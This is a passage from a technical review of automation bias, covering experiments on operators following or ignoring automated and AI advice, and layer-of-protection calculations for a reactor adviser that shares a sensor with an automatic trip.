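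Manzey and colleagues found no significant difference between the three versions, but with 14 students in each group they could easily have missed one. They cite earlier experiments that did find a difference. In one, wrong information about ice on the aircraft made pilots' decisions in a simulator worse, and wrong information combined with a recommended response made them worse still. It is therefore too early to conclude that showing operators a diagnosis is as risky as telling them what to do.

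When the experimenters took the aid away, the students who had used the less automated versions stabilised the system by hand better than they had at the start. Those who had used the most automated version did not, presumably because they had not had the practice.

The second experiment, with 88 engineering students, used only the most automated version. Half of the students saw the aid fail at the start of the session and half did not. Within each half, the aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one that the experimenters were interested in. Nine of the 44 students who had never seen it fail followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had. (Training can make use of this effect, as a later section explains.)

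Error rates vary widely even within this line of research. Among students who had not seen the aid fail, the rate was 36% in the first experiment and 20% in the second, with the same version of the aid. Manzey and colleagues also cite two similar earlier experiments in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis. The groups were small, so chance explains some of the spread, but a range this wide suggests the details of the task and the training matter a great deal.

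### What causes the errors

The simplest explanation is that people stop checking. Another is that they see the contradictory reading but give it less weight because a computer disagrees. In three studies, Skitka gave 200 students written emergencies in which a computer and the gauges disagreed, and stated how reliable each source was. The students were given both readings, so they did not have to check the gauges themselves. On average, they showed no preference for the computer. When both sources called for action but disagreed on, for example, which of two aircraft engines to shut down, students mostly sided with the more reliable source. People who see both readings side by side therefore seem to weigh them sensibly, which suggests that the flight-simulator students had failed to look at the gauges.

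In the written studies, when one source called for action and the other for none, students also leaned towards action, even if the source recommending it was the less reliable one. In a scenario about an overheating nuclear reactor, they tended to favour a shutdown whether the warning came from the computer or the gauges. An operator who properly takes in a coolant alarm might therefore lean towards overruling a recommendation to continue. But these students had no real production to lose, and the scenario showed them the conflict between the sources directly.

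Manzey and colleagues logged which readings each student opened and found that failing to look only partly explains why students accepted a wrong diagnosis. In their first experiment, 18 students followed the wrong diagnosis, and 11 of them had opened every reading they needed to reject it. The students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, while those who missed it spent the same time as usual.

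In the second experiment, the simulation stopped as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the wrong diagnosis, and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. Of the 11 students who accepted it, six had not checked everything. Another four had checked everything but could not correctly report what they had seen, which Manzey and colleagues call "looking-but-not-seeing". Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow, which would have fitted the aid's diagnosis, when the flow on the screen was far below normal. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Logs or signed checklists would have shown that the four students who misreported the readings had checked everything, which is a problem for any company that relies on such records as proof of oversight.

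What people say about their trust in a system seems to be a poor guide to whether they check it. Students who had never seen the aid fail reported more trust as the correct diagnoses accumulated, yet those who had seen 20 were no more likely to follow the wrong diagnosis than those who had seen five. After an early failure, trust dropped sharply and then slowly recovered, while checking stayed close to complete for the rest of the session. However, 20 correct diagnoses take only a couple of hours, so these results don't show what effect ten years of good service would have.

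A feeling that the aid has taken over responsibility may be more important. In the flight simulator, students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). But Skitka asked about this after the trials, so the students may have been describing how they had behaved rather than why.

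Workload cannot be the whole cause either. In the life-support experiment, the unaided students reported a higher workload than the aided ones but were far better at diagnosing the critical fault. The effort a particular check takes does seem to matter. Checking was 98% complete when students could verify a diagnosis by opening two readings, but 91% complete when they also had to adjust the system and watch how it reacted. Students with the most automated version were the most likely to skip that extra step.

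The rarity of failures is the hardest cause to study, because an experiment that lasts an afternoon cannot reproduce a hazard that arises once in ten years. The students in the flight simulator met a dozen failures in little over an hour and still made many errors, so people can miss failures even when they are frequent. People are probably even more likely to miss failures when they are rare.

### Whether heavy reliance can be rational

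Following wrong advice does not prove bias. Checking takes time and attention, and someone who checks all of a reliable aid's advice may do worse overall than someone who checks selectively. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes the psychologists Moray and Inagaki, who argued in 2000 that calling behaviour complacent amounts to blaming the operator for failing to detect a signal. Alberdi (2009) similarly objects to the term "over-reliance" because it implies a cause that may be wrong, and companies then respond with training or new procedures that do not address the real one.

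The objection can be written as a simple calculation. Let p be the chance that the advice is wrong, d the chance that a check would reveal this in time, L the loss from following wrong advice and c the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when

p × d × L > c.

Suppose a check takes one minute and catches 90% of errors, and each uncaught error wastes 1,000 minutes of work. Checking then saves time overall only if the advice is wrong more than about once in 900 times. Someone who doesn't check an aid that is wrong once in 5,000 times is therefore acting sensibly, but will eventually follow wrong advice.

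But the chance of error varies. On an ordinary day, the reactor adviser's "continue" is almost certainly right. When the low-flow alarm sounds, the same advice is much more likely to be wrong, and an error could mean losing the reactor and the people near it. An operator could reasonably ignore the pressure gauge for months, but not during those 12 minutes. The rational argument is therefore a better excuse for routine inattention than for following the adviser during an alarm.

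To answer the objection, an experiment must show that people checked less than the probabilities and consequences justified, not just that they went wrong on a rare occasion when the aid failed. The participants must know how reliable the aid and the other instruments are, and what they lose by making an error. The experimenters need to measure checking both when the aid is right and when it is wrong, and they need an unaided group to show that the problem was solvable.

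The flight-simulator experiment meets some of these conditions. The students knew that the gauges were always right, and the unaided group made almost no errors on the critical events. But the students received course credit however they performed, so those who relied on the aid may have reasonably accepted some errors in exchange for less effort, especially as their overall scores were higher.

The life-support experiments provide better evidence. Students who skipped a check may have been saving effort, but the 11 who opened every necessary reading had already made most of that effort and gained nothing from it. A defender of the rational view could reply that paying attention takes effort too, and that these students opened the readings only because the experimenters had told them to. However, the timing suggests that catching the error did not require constant vigilance. On earlier faults,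 the students who later caught the error spent about as long on each reading as these 11 did, and the two groups differed only once the readings contradicted the aid.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addresses the objection more formally. It calculates how often a person doing several flight tasks at once should look at an automated one, and assigns a penalty to departures from that pattern. When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, people whose automation had been constantly and highly reliable incurred higher penalties. This is the right kind of evidence because it compares people with an optimum instead of judging them by one failure. But the result depends on the penalties the modellers chose, and a different set could make the same behaviour look reasonable.

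The answer affects what a company should change. If operators skip checks because each one takes too long, reminding them about automation bias will achieve little, and making the checks quicker should work better. The answer also affects blame. Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that a single wrong decision can prove bias in court, and there is more reason for that doubt if the decision was a reasonable risk.

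### Ignoring good advice

Operators can also rely on an aid too little. Human-factors researchers call this disuse, and false alarms are often the cause, as *Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains. If the reactor adviser wrongly recommended quenching once a year, operators would see ten false recommendations for every real cooling failure. An operator who ignored every recommendation would be right ten times out of eleven and could lose the reactor the other time. Each mistaken quench also ruins a batch, so operators would soon have a reason to wait before quenching.

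*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured how often people followed wrong advice and how often they rejected correct advice, in an experiment with cadets at the US military academy at West Point and 1,592 members of the American public. The public followed wrong advice in 9% of trials, and the cadets were less susceptible, but they were not similarly better at accepting correct advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they followed wrong advice. Someone who rejected all advice would score perfectly in an experiment that measured only how often people followed wrong advice.

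The older experiments also contain signs of excessive doubt. In the flight simulator, the aid gave correct instructions 94% of the time, but the students who used it estimated 82% on average. They still followed most of its wrong instructions, so a person can underrate an aid and over-rely on it at the same time.

People who distrust an aid may still use it. In the life-support experiment, students who had seen the aid fail trusted it less and checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. This was possible only because they could open the readings with a click.

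### What recent research adds

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed labels suggested by an AI system. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort, or when they viewed AI more favourably. The effect of effort matches Manzey and colleagues' finding on difficult checks.

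Some recent experiments find no automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. All four that found none had tested experts on tasks like their own work. Other studies of that kind did find the bias, but their evidence was much weaker than in the remaining studies. Many of those had paid online workers to judge things they knew little about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. People paid by the task have a reason to accept the system's advice and move on, so the survey suggests that a lack of incentive to judge carefully may explain much of the effect.

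Medical experiments show that experts are also prone to automation bias. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above or below 25%, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. Across 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of the threshold 67 times. 29 of these switches corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a right answer with a wrong one (about 7% of all assessments), so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure did not change how often the experts switched to a wrong answer, but it appeared to make their errors larger.

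*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. The AI system was fictitious and wrong far more often than a usable product would be, so these figures do not carry over to a hospital. They do show that experienced radiologists also need to check the suggestions, since the most experienced group still got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong.

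The headline rates from these experiments are hard to compare because they count different things.

| Experiment | People | Rate | What the rate counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka, flight simulator | Students | 65% | Wrong instructions that people followed |
| Manzey and colleagues, first experiment | Engineering students | 43% | People who followed one wrong diagnosis |
| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, no earlier failure | Engineering students | 20% | People who followed one wrong diagnosis |
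| Manzey and colleagues, second experiment, after an earlier failure | Engineering students | 5% | People who followed one wrong diagnosis |
| *What is Human in Judgment?* | American public | 9% | Trials in which people followed wrong advice |
| *Stuck on Suggestions* | Pathology experts | 7% | All assessments in which advice overturned a right answer |

The 7% for pathologists is less reassuring than it looks beside the 43% for engineering students, because it is a share of all assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the expert had already made a mistake. The rate must be higher among cases where the expert was right and the AI was wrong. The pathologists had also made their own estimates before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them.

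There is less evidence on language models. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised trial in which physicians using a current language model showed significant automation bias in their diagnoses. Fluent, confident prose might cause a stronger bias than a coloured warning light does, but *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that tested this directly.

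### How far students stand in for operators

Manzey and colleagues consider engineering students broadly similar to the people who operate such systems. They see the short time scale as a bigger limitation, because habits that form over months or years at work had only a few hours to form in the laboratory.

Unlike the students, operators know the process, could be injured in an accident, and have to answer for what they did. The findings on experts doing familiar tasks suggest that these things help. But operators also have disadvantages that the students did not. They work night shifts, managers expect them to keep production going, and they may have followed the same system's correct advice hundreds of times. The pilots and radiologists who made the same errors had years of training and professional standards.

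The experiments are therefore good evidence that automation bias is not limited to student subjects in laboratories and that access to the instruments alone does not prevent it. They don't reliably show how often a particular crew would follow a wrong recommendation to continue, since a company could cite one of them to support using 5% in its risk calculation and a critic could cite one to support 43%.

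## Evidence from simulated control rooms and from language-model advisers

In two of three emergencies in a simulated chemical control room, people with an AI-based decision-support system reacted about three minutes sooner than people without one. However, they were no better at bringing the plant back to normal. The researchers never planted wrong advice, so the experiments cannot show how people cope with it. Tests of language models measure how often a model is wrong about a dangerous substance, but nobody in them has to act on its answers.

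### The formaldehyde-plant experiments

The experiments used the simulated formaldehyde plant described earlier, with its 80 alarms. The 92 volunteers were 25 years old on average, and most were master's students in chemical engineering at the Politecnico di Torino in Italy (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024, *Experiment data*). The researchers divided them into four groups.

| Group | Alarms | Written procedures | AI recommendations |
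|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Unranked | On paper | No |
| Ranked alarms | Ranked by priority | On paper | No |
| On-screen procedures | Ranked by priority | On screen | No |
| AI system | Ranked by priority | On screen | Yes |

Each row differs from the one above it in one way, so comparing the last two groups shows the effect of adding the AI recommendations. Participants in the AI group could use the recommendations, the on-screen procedures or both.

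Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, report that participants watched a five-minute video and then trained for 30 to 45 minutes. Everyone then worked through the same three scenarios, from the easiest to the hardest, each lasting 15 to 18 minutes:

- **Pressure control fails.** Nitrogen normally keeps up the pressure in the methanol tank as a pump draws methanol out. The automatic control stops working, and the participant has to set the nitrogen flow by hand before the tank collapses inwards.
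- **The nitrogen supply fails.** The participant has to switch to the backup and slow the pump for the two minutes that the backup takes to start.
- **Temperature control fails.** Adjusting the cooling water by hand does not work. The participant has to call a supervisor, who sends someone to make the repair, and must keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime while many other alarms sound.

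Ranking the alarms made a clear difference in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024). Members of the baseline group could not tell which alarm was critical, so they reacted more slowly than the other groups, opened more displays than they needed and acknowledged more alarms. Some of them followed the wrong procedure first. Ranking alarms is the simplest of the aids and involves no advice that could be wrong.

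The results for procedures are less clear. The group with ranked alarms and paper procedures rated its procedures slightly more helpful than the other groups did theirs. But each participant used only one set-up, so no participant compared paper procedures with on-screen ones, and procedures rated as more helpful may not be faster to use.

### How the system chose its advice

Mietkiewicz and colleagues used a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model that follows the process over time. The AI system produces a recommendation in four steps.

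1. **Detect a conflict between readings.** The software compares how likely the readings e₁ to eₙ are together with how likely they would be if they were unrelated:

   conflict = log [ P(e₁) × … × P(eₙ) / P(e₁, …, eₙ) ]

   A positive value means that the readings fit together badly. In automatic mode, for example, the nitrogen flow should be about 4 cubic metres an hour, so a much lower flow conflicts with the "automatic" setting.
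2. **Find a fault that explains the conflict.** The software adds a possible fault to the evidence and recalculates. If the value becomes negative, the fault explains the readings and becomes the diagnosis.
3. **Compare the possible actions.** The software forecasts the next ten minutes in one-minute steps, using physical equations such as the gas law. It then recommends the action a with the highest expected utility:

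   EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | e)

Here h is a possible outcome, P(h | e) is its probability given the readings, and U is its value or cost. Mietkiewicz and colleagues put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million.
4. **Refine the number.** The influence diagram recommends a range, such as a nitrogen flow of 4 to 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, which learned by trial and error, proposes an exact value, such as 5.6. The screen shows that value if it falls within the range and otherwise shows the range.

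An engineer can inspect every fault, probability and cost in the diagram, which is an advantage in a hazardous plant. The last step also prevents the less transparent program from recommending anything outside the range.

The method can still give a wrong recommendation when a sensor fails. In the reactor example, the coolant flow reads low while the drifted temperature sensor reads normal. These readings conflict, because a reactor without cooling should heat up. A broken flow meter would explain them by itself, but a bad temperature sensor would explain them only if the cooling had also failed. If the two instruments fail equally often, the broken flow meter is the more likely explanation, and software that accepted it would recommend "continue". An operator who saw only the recommendation would not know that the readings disagreed. Showing the conflict would give the operator a reason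 to check the pressure gauge.

### Faster reactions, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues compared 25 people in the AI group with 23 who had only on-screen procedures. They had usable timing data for 21 people in each group. The table gives average times in seconds. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the AI system had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.

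| Scenario | Action | On-screen procedures | AI system | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | Switch to manual control | 276 | 107 | below 0.005 |
| Pressure control | Set the right value | 339 | 259 | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | Switch to manual control | 267 | 63 | below 0.005 |
| Nitrogen supply | Set the right value | 361 | 155 | below 0.005 |
| Temperature control | Switch to manual control | 190 | 117 | 0.14 |
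| Temperature control | Set the right value | 788 | 680 | 0.08 |

A gain of about three minutes would be a quarter of the time available in the reactor example. But part of the gain probably came from earlier warning, because the AI system could identify the cause of a fault before the first alarm sounded, while the other group had to notice the fault unaided. A predictive alarm without recommendations might have saved some of that time. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the early warning from that of the advice, because no group received the warning alone.

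The times also varied widely within the AI group. In the pressure scenario, the time to switch to manual control had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, which is larger than the average. Some participants must have switched almost at once while others took several minutes, so the average is a poor predictor of how long one operator would take.

Acting sooner did not clearly protect the plant better. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, found almost no difference between the two groups in how well they recovered from the alarms or in the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor. Mietkiewicz and colleagues report better "overall performance" with the AI system, but they graded it by recovery time. They labelled the fastest quarter of participants "optimal", the next quarter "good"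 and everyone else "poor", so about half had to be "poor" even if every tank survived.

The AI system helped least in the temperature scenario, which was the hardest. Its recommended cooling temperature kept rising and falling, so participants had to make constant adjustments while handling other alarms. Abbas and colleagues observe that the program could make these adjustments faster than a person. Even correct advice can therefore be of little use if it changes faster than an operator can carry it out. Participants also had trouble following simple instructions. Amazu and colleagues report that the supervisor told them to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but none of them attended to it exclusively.

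The evidence on workload is weaker than Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest. They write that the AI system noticeably reduced workload, but overall scores on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire, did not differ significantly between the groups. Of the index's six components, only frustration was significantly lower with the system. Heart rates were also lower, but that result was borderline and came from only 31 people.

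Amazu and colleagues report that many participants preferred the on-screen procedures to the AI system's recommendations, and some turned to the AI system only when running out of time. Those who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted, became confused and stopped using the AI system. The recommendations were shorter than the procedures because they left out steps the situation did not require, so the two could seem contradictory even when both were correct. An operator in a real plant might reject good advice for the same reason.

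### Whether awareness fell

Situation awareness means knowing what is happening in the plant, why it is happening and what is likely to happen next. Two papers on these experiments seem to conflict on how AI support affected it. Mietkiewicz and colleagues found lower awareness in the AI group and warn that operators may come to depend too much on the system. Abbas and colleagues claim in their abstract that awareness increased.

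The two papers compare the same groups of 23 and 25 people and use the same questionnaires, so differences in sample or measure do not explain the disagreement. The contradiction is within the paper by Abbas and colleagues, who report lower awareness in the AI group in their results and discussion but claim an improvement in their abstract and conclusion. Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) repeat the claim in the abstract of the journal version, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, but warn in its introduction that awareness could fall. The two papers' findings therefore agree, and the abstracts that claim an improvement are wrong.

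The claim of an improvement may come from a comparison within the AI group, where participants who followed the advice more closely tended to score higher on awareness. But people who already understand a situation may find it easier to follow advice about it, so the pattern does not show that the system improved anyone's understanding. Abbas and colleagues also searched for correlations among dozens of measures and highlighted those above 0.4. With 25 people, chance alone produces a correlation that strong about one time in 20, so some of these patterns are probably accidental.

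The finding that awareness fell has weaknesses of its own. On one questionnaire, participants rated their own awareness after each scenario, and the groups did not differ significantly on any of its ten items. The difference appeared on the other measure, for which researchers asked three questions during the scenario and scored each answer from 1 to 5. The researchers asked the two groups different questions:

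| Stage | Without the AI system | With the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Which alarm needs checking first, and why? | What is the AI system about? |
| Planning a response | Why did the alarm sound, and what will you do? | What was the suggestion, and was it clear what to do and why? |
| After acting | What will change in the plant now, and why? | The same question |

The AI group's first question could also come as early as the second minute, when there was less to know, whereas most participants answered at about the sixth, eighth and twelfth minutes. The researchers knew which group each person belonged to, which may have influenced their scoring.

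These differences do not explain the whole result. The last question had the same wording for both groups, and if the published scores follow the order of the questions, the AI group did significantly worse on it. That question also best tests whether people understand the process, because they have to predict the effect of what they have just done. The AI group also did significantly worse on the first question, but this is harder to interpret because the wording differed most there. The groups' scores on the planning question did not differ significantly.

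The way participants gathered information also suggests that their awareness fell. The AI group opened fewer displays of the plant's sections, and eye-tracking showed that they looked more at the suggestions than at the procedures. Abbas and colleagues interpret the use of fewer displays as a sign that the system made the task simpler. It could equally mean that participants saw less of the evidence needed to notice a mistake. A fall in awareness is therefore likely, but the experiment gives no reliable estimate of its size.

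Participants' ratings of their own awareness stayed about the same, so if their awareness did fall, they did not seem to notice. A company that asked its operators whether they still understood the process might get a reassuring but wrong answer.

### Why the experiments cannot measure commission errors

The system sometimes began with the wrong diagnosis. In the nitrogen scenario, it first diagnosed a fault in the automatic control. About ten seconds later, with the flow still low, it instead diagnosed a fault in the primary nitrogen supply and recommended using the backup. In the temperature scenario, it first recommended a manual adjustment that could not work, then recommended calling the supervisor. In both cases the system replaced its own advice, so participants did not have to discover the error from other readings.

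The experiments cannot measure commission errors, because none of the papers describes a scenario in which the system kept giving wrong advice while the instruments contradicted it. They also cannot measure omission errors, because the system did not stay silent during a fault.

The scoring would have hidden any commission errors that occurred. Abbas and colleagues consider the recommended values "ideally optimal" and count any difference between the recommendation and the participant's action as human error. A participant who correctly rejected a bad recommendation would therefore have received a worse score than one who followed it. In the journal version, they support their assumption with simulations in which following the recommendations exactly brought the process back to normal by the best route. The simulations are reasonable evidence for the faults they covered, but not for faults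 missing from the model.

This assumption also makes checking the advice look worse than it may be. Some participants looked almost only at the system's advice, some relied on the procedures, and some compared the two. Abbas and colleagues describe one participant who compared them and recovered more slowly, with more alarms and worse consequences, than another who followed the advice closely. Two people are too few to support a conclusion. In any case, when the advice is right, checking it takes time and cannot find an error. A company that used these results to discourage checking would be relying on an experiment in which checking could not help.

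The participants' inexperience is a further limitation. They had less than an hour of training and on average rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5. Experienced operators might gain less speed from the system because they already know what to do. They might also notice a bad recommendation more easily, but these experiments provide no evidence on that.

### Predicting which participants would fail

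Abbas and colleagues also tried to predict failures from the way participants worked. They used a hidden Markov model, which uses a sequence of observations to infer a state that cannot be observed directly. Here the hidden state was whether the participant was heading for failure, and the observations included plant readings, alarms, and actions such as opening a procedure or switching a control to manual. In the temperature scenario, the model identified this state with 95.8% accuracy, and in the examples they show, it identified it well before the failure.

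That figure probably overstates how well the model would work in a plant. Abbas and colleagues explain how they tuned the model but do not describe a test on new participants, and a model fitted to a few dozen people can learn their peculiarities. The model also mixes the operator's behaviour with the state of the plant, and a rising reactor temperature predicts overheating whoever the operator is. Readings, alarms and actions all contributed strongly to the model's inputs, so the result does not identify any habit that separates good operators from bad ones.

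The individual correlations are easier to interpret but not very surprising. People who acted sooner also recovered the plant sooner, partly because recovery time includes the wait before the first action. Slower recoveries also tended to come with more alarms, though each can cause the other.

Abbas and colleagues propose using such predictions to warn operators or, if they agree, to automate the recovery. The system would ask for agreement just when the model predicted that the operator was losing control, which is also when the operator would be least able to judge whether the automation was right. They also hope to build a digital copy of an operator to run future experiments without people. These data come only from people who received sound advice, so a copy based on them could not show how anyone responds to a persistent error.

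### Decision support for nuclear operators

Nuclear operators face a similar problem when they must work out which of many written procedures fits an abnormal event. Hsieh and colleagues (2012), whose experiment Abbas and colleagues summarise, tested a system that helps with this choice by comparing the symptoms with a database and helping operators filter out irrelevant information. The participants were 32 graduate students who had backgrounds similar to those of new nuclear operators and had passed a qualification test. With the system, errors and decision time each fell by 25%, accuracy rose by 18%, and participants reported a lower mental workload.

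These gains are useful because a crew that starts the wrong procedure may take a series of wrong steps. For the same reason, a wrong suggestion from such a system could do more harm than one wrong setting. The results show the benefit of having the system but not how often people would follow it to the wrong procedure. Mietkiewicz and colleagues also point out that the experiment did not measure situation awareness, so it would have missed a drop in awareness like the one in the formaldehyde plant. Licensed operators work in crews and practise emergencies regularly, and both could change the result.

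Another nuclear system, by Kang and Lee (2022), guides the first response to an emergency. Abbas and colleagues report that it reduced the number of tasks by 95% in tests on simulated scenarios. Kang and Lee acknowledge that its effectiveness still needs rigorous verification and that it depends on fixed rules, which may not fit an unforeseen event. The number of tasks also does not measure how well people perform those that remain. Some of the eliminated tasks may be how operators learn the state of the plant. If so, operators would know least about the plant during events that the rules do not cover.

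### Language models as advisers

An influence diagram can advise only on faults and actions that engineers have put into it. A language model will answer almost any question about a substance or a fault, including questions that nobody tested. How often its errors lead to wrong actions depends on two separate quantities:

P(person acts on an error) = P(model is wrong) × P(person follows the advice, given that it is wrong)

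Tests of chemical-safety knowledge measure the first quantity on the right-hand side. Experiments on automation bias measure the second, though most of these experiments used other kinds of decision aid.

The emergency-response test by Surana and colleagues, described earlier, shows how hard it is to turn a test score into an error rate. The best score, GPT-4o's 52.7%, does not mean that 47.3% of its answers were wrong, because partly correct answers earned half marks. If c is the share of fully correct answers and h the share of partly correct ones, then

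c + h/2 = 0.527.

The share of completely wrong answers behind this score could be anywhere from zero, with 94.6% partly correct and 5.4% fully correct, to 47.3%, with the rest fully correct. These extremes would pose very different problems for a fire crew, who may reject a completely wrong answer because it looks odd but are more likely to believe a partly correct one. For example, an answer might name the right protective clothing but the wrong evacuation distance, and the correct part makes the rest more believable.

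The score also treats overestimates and underestimates of evacuation distance alike. A distance that is far too large can tie up crews and move people unnecessarily, while one that is too small leaves people in the toxic cloud. The models in the test tended to overestimate distances, which is usually safer, unless moving people takes them through the cloud. A more useful test would report dangerous underestimates separately. It would also include cases in which the crew has misidentified the substance, because a model can then give correct advice for the wrong substance.

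Nobody in that test had to respond to a spill, so it did not measure how often people act on the errors. The closest evidence is the randomised trial of physicians mentioned earlier, but it does not show how often people would do so in chemical emergencies, where they have less time and often less information.

Multiplying the error rate from one study by the rate at which people follow errors in another would be misleading, because the second rate depends on the kind of error and on how reliable the model usually is. People are more likely to catch an absurd answer than a plausible one. They may also stop checking a model that is rarely wrong. If an old model is wrong 20% of the time and people follow 40% of its errors, they act on an error in 8% of cases. If a newer model is wrong only 2% of the time but people have stopped checking and follow 80% of its errors, they act on an error in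 1.6% of cases. The newer model is much safer overall, but people now catch only one error in five instead of three in five. A company that still uses the old catch rate will overestimate how much protection its operators provide.

The plant-troubleshooting design by Vyas and colleagues, described earlier, uses rules or a plant simulation to catch a language model's errors. The range check in the formaldehyde system is a simpler version of the same idea. Such a validator can remove many bad proposals, but it cannot catch an error that it shares with the model. If a drifted temperature sensor feeds both the language model and the simulation, a recommendation to "continue" will pass the check. The operator will then have even less reason to look at the pressure gauge, because a second program has approved the recommendation.

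## How much protection an operator's check adds

With the figures assumed for the reactor, the adviser makes the operator about a third less likely to fail when the cooling fails. That benefit disappears if the advice is wrong in more than about one cooling failure in ten. It can also disappear if the adviser reads the same sensor as the automatic trip, because one fault can then defeat both the operator and the trip. Even a real improvement may not count in a company's risk calculation, because safety standards limit the risk reduction the company can claim for an operator's response, usually to a factor of ten.

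### Layer-of-protection analysis

Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to estimate how often a fault will lead to an accident. They estimate how many times a year the fault occurs, then multiply by the probability of failure on demand of each layer that could stop it. For a cooling failure in the reactor, the layers are the unaided operator, the automatic trip and the relief system:

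0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 per year

The resulting chance of an accident is one in a million each year. Because the layers must be independent, the trip's probability of failure must still be 0.01 when the operator has already failed.

A company needs a benchmark to decide whether one in a million is low enough. The Process Safety Leadership Group's *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, written by British regulators, industry and trade unions, provides one for fuel tanks. For an accident that would kill two to ten people, it treats a yearly chance below one in a million as broadly acceptable. If the chance is between one in a million and one in 10,000, the company must show that it has reduced the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. By this benchmark, the reactor's estimated risk is exactly at the broadly acceptable limit. If the analysts decided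 that 12 minutes was too short to give the operator any credit, the estimate would rise to one in 100,000.

The estimate also depends on finding every cause. After HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined a sample of real analyses for fuel tanks, the Process Safety Leadership Group warned that the lists of causes in those analyses were incomplete. The analysts may therefore have underestimated how often the protections would have to work. Causes can also become more frequent without any change to the equipment. For example, an analyst may count only the cooling failures that occur while a batch is reacting, and that count will be too low if the company later runs more batches.

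### When advice helps and when it hurts

With the adviser switched on, the operator can fail in two ways: by following wrong advice, or by failing to act in time despite right advice. Let w be the chance that the advice is wrong during a cooling failure, f the chance that the operator follows wrong advice, and e the chance that the operator fails although the advice is right. The operator's probability of failure on demand is then

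w × f + (1 − w) × e

Suppose the advice is wrong in 5% of cooling failures, operators follow 60% of the wrong advice, and they fail 4% of the time when the advice is right. The result is

0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.04 = 0.068

This is better than the unaided operator's 0.1. If the advice is wrong in 15% of cooling failures and nothing else changes, the result is 0.124, which is worse than having no adviser. The break-even point is where the formula equals 0.1:

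w = (0.1 − e) / (f − e) = 0.06 / 0.56 ≈ 10.7%

These inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to them. The next table keeps the 4% and changes only how often operators follow wrong advice. All the rates except 60% come from the life-support experiments with students described earlier.

| Wrong advice that operators follow | Share of wrong advice at which the adviser stops helping |
|---|---|
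| 5% | Never; it helps however often it is wrong |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 43% | 15.4% |
| 60% | 10.7% |
| 75% | 8.5% |

The formula slightly overstates the adviser's benefit because it assumes that an operator who rejects wrong advice always saves the reactor. That operator still has to work out what to do, with less time left. If operators fail one time in ten after rejecting the advice, as they do without an adviser, the break-even point falls from 10.7% to exactly 10%.

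Experiments could supply most of the inputs. A company can simulate cooling failures with right advice, wrong advice and no adviser, and count how often its operators fail in each case. The share of wrong advice is harder to measure, because only advice given during cooling failures counts. With one cooling failure a decade, the plant's records will never contain enough cases, so the company has to test the software on simulated faults, including sensor faults. It should be cautious about the vendor's figures, since the Process Safety Leadership Group warns that manufacturers may obtain performance data in idealised conditions and that equipment may do considerably worse on a real site.

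Layer-of-protection analysis counts only the emergencies that operators fail to stop. It leaves out their ability to recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown, which *Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Deviations in Time* (2017) gives as a reason to value their response. An operator who quenched the reactor at every alarm would get an excellent score but ruin many good batches, and a simple automatic device could do the same job more reliably. A company that keeps a person in the decision for their judgement therefore also needs to measure the share of false alarms after which operators quench a healthy batch.

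### What a shared sensor does

So far, the adviser's errors have been independent of the trip's failures. Now suppose that half of the trip's 0.01 probability of failure comes from a temperature sensor that can drift and read low. The same sensor feeds the operator's alarm and the adviser. If the sensor has drifted when the cooling fails, the trip does not act, the alarm stays silent and the adviser recommends "continue". The operator has no reason to intervene, so assume that the operator never does.

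The operator and the trip can then fail together in two ways. With probability 0.005, the sensor has drifted and both fail. Otherwise the trip fails for some other reason, also with probability 0.005, and the operator fails separately with probability 0.068:

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 × 0.068 ≈ 0.0053

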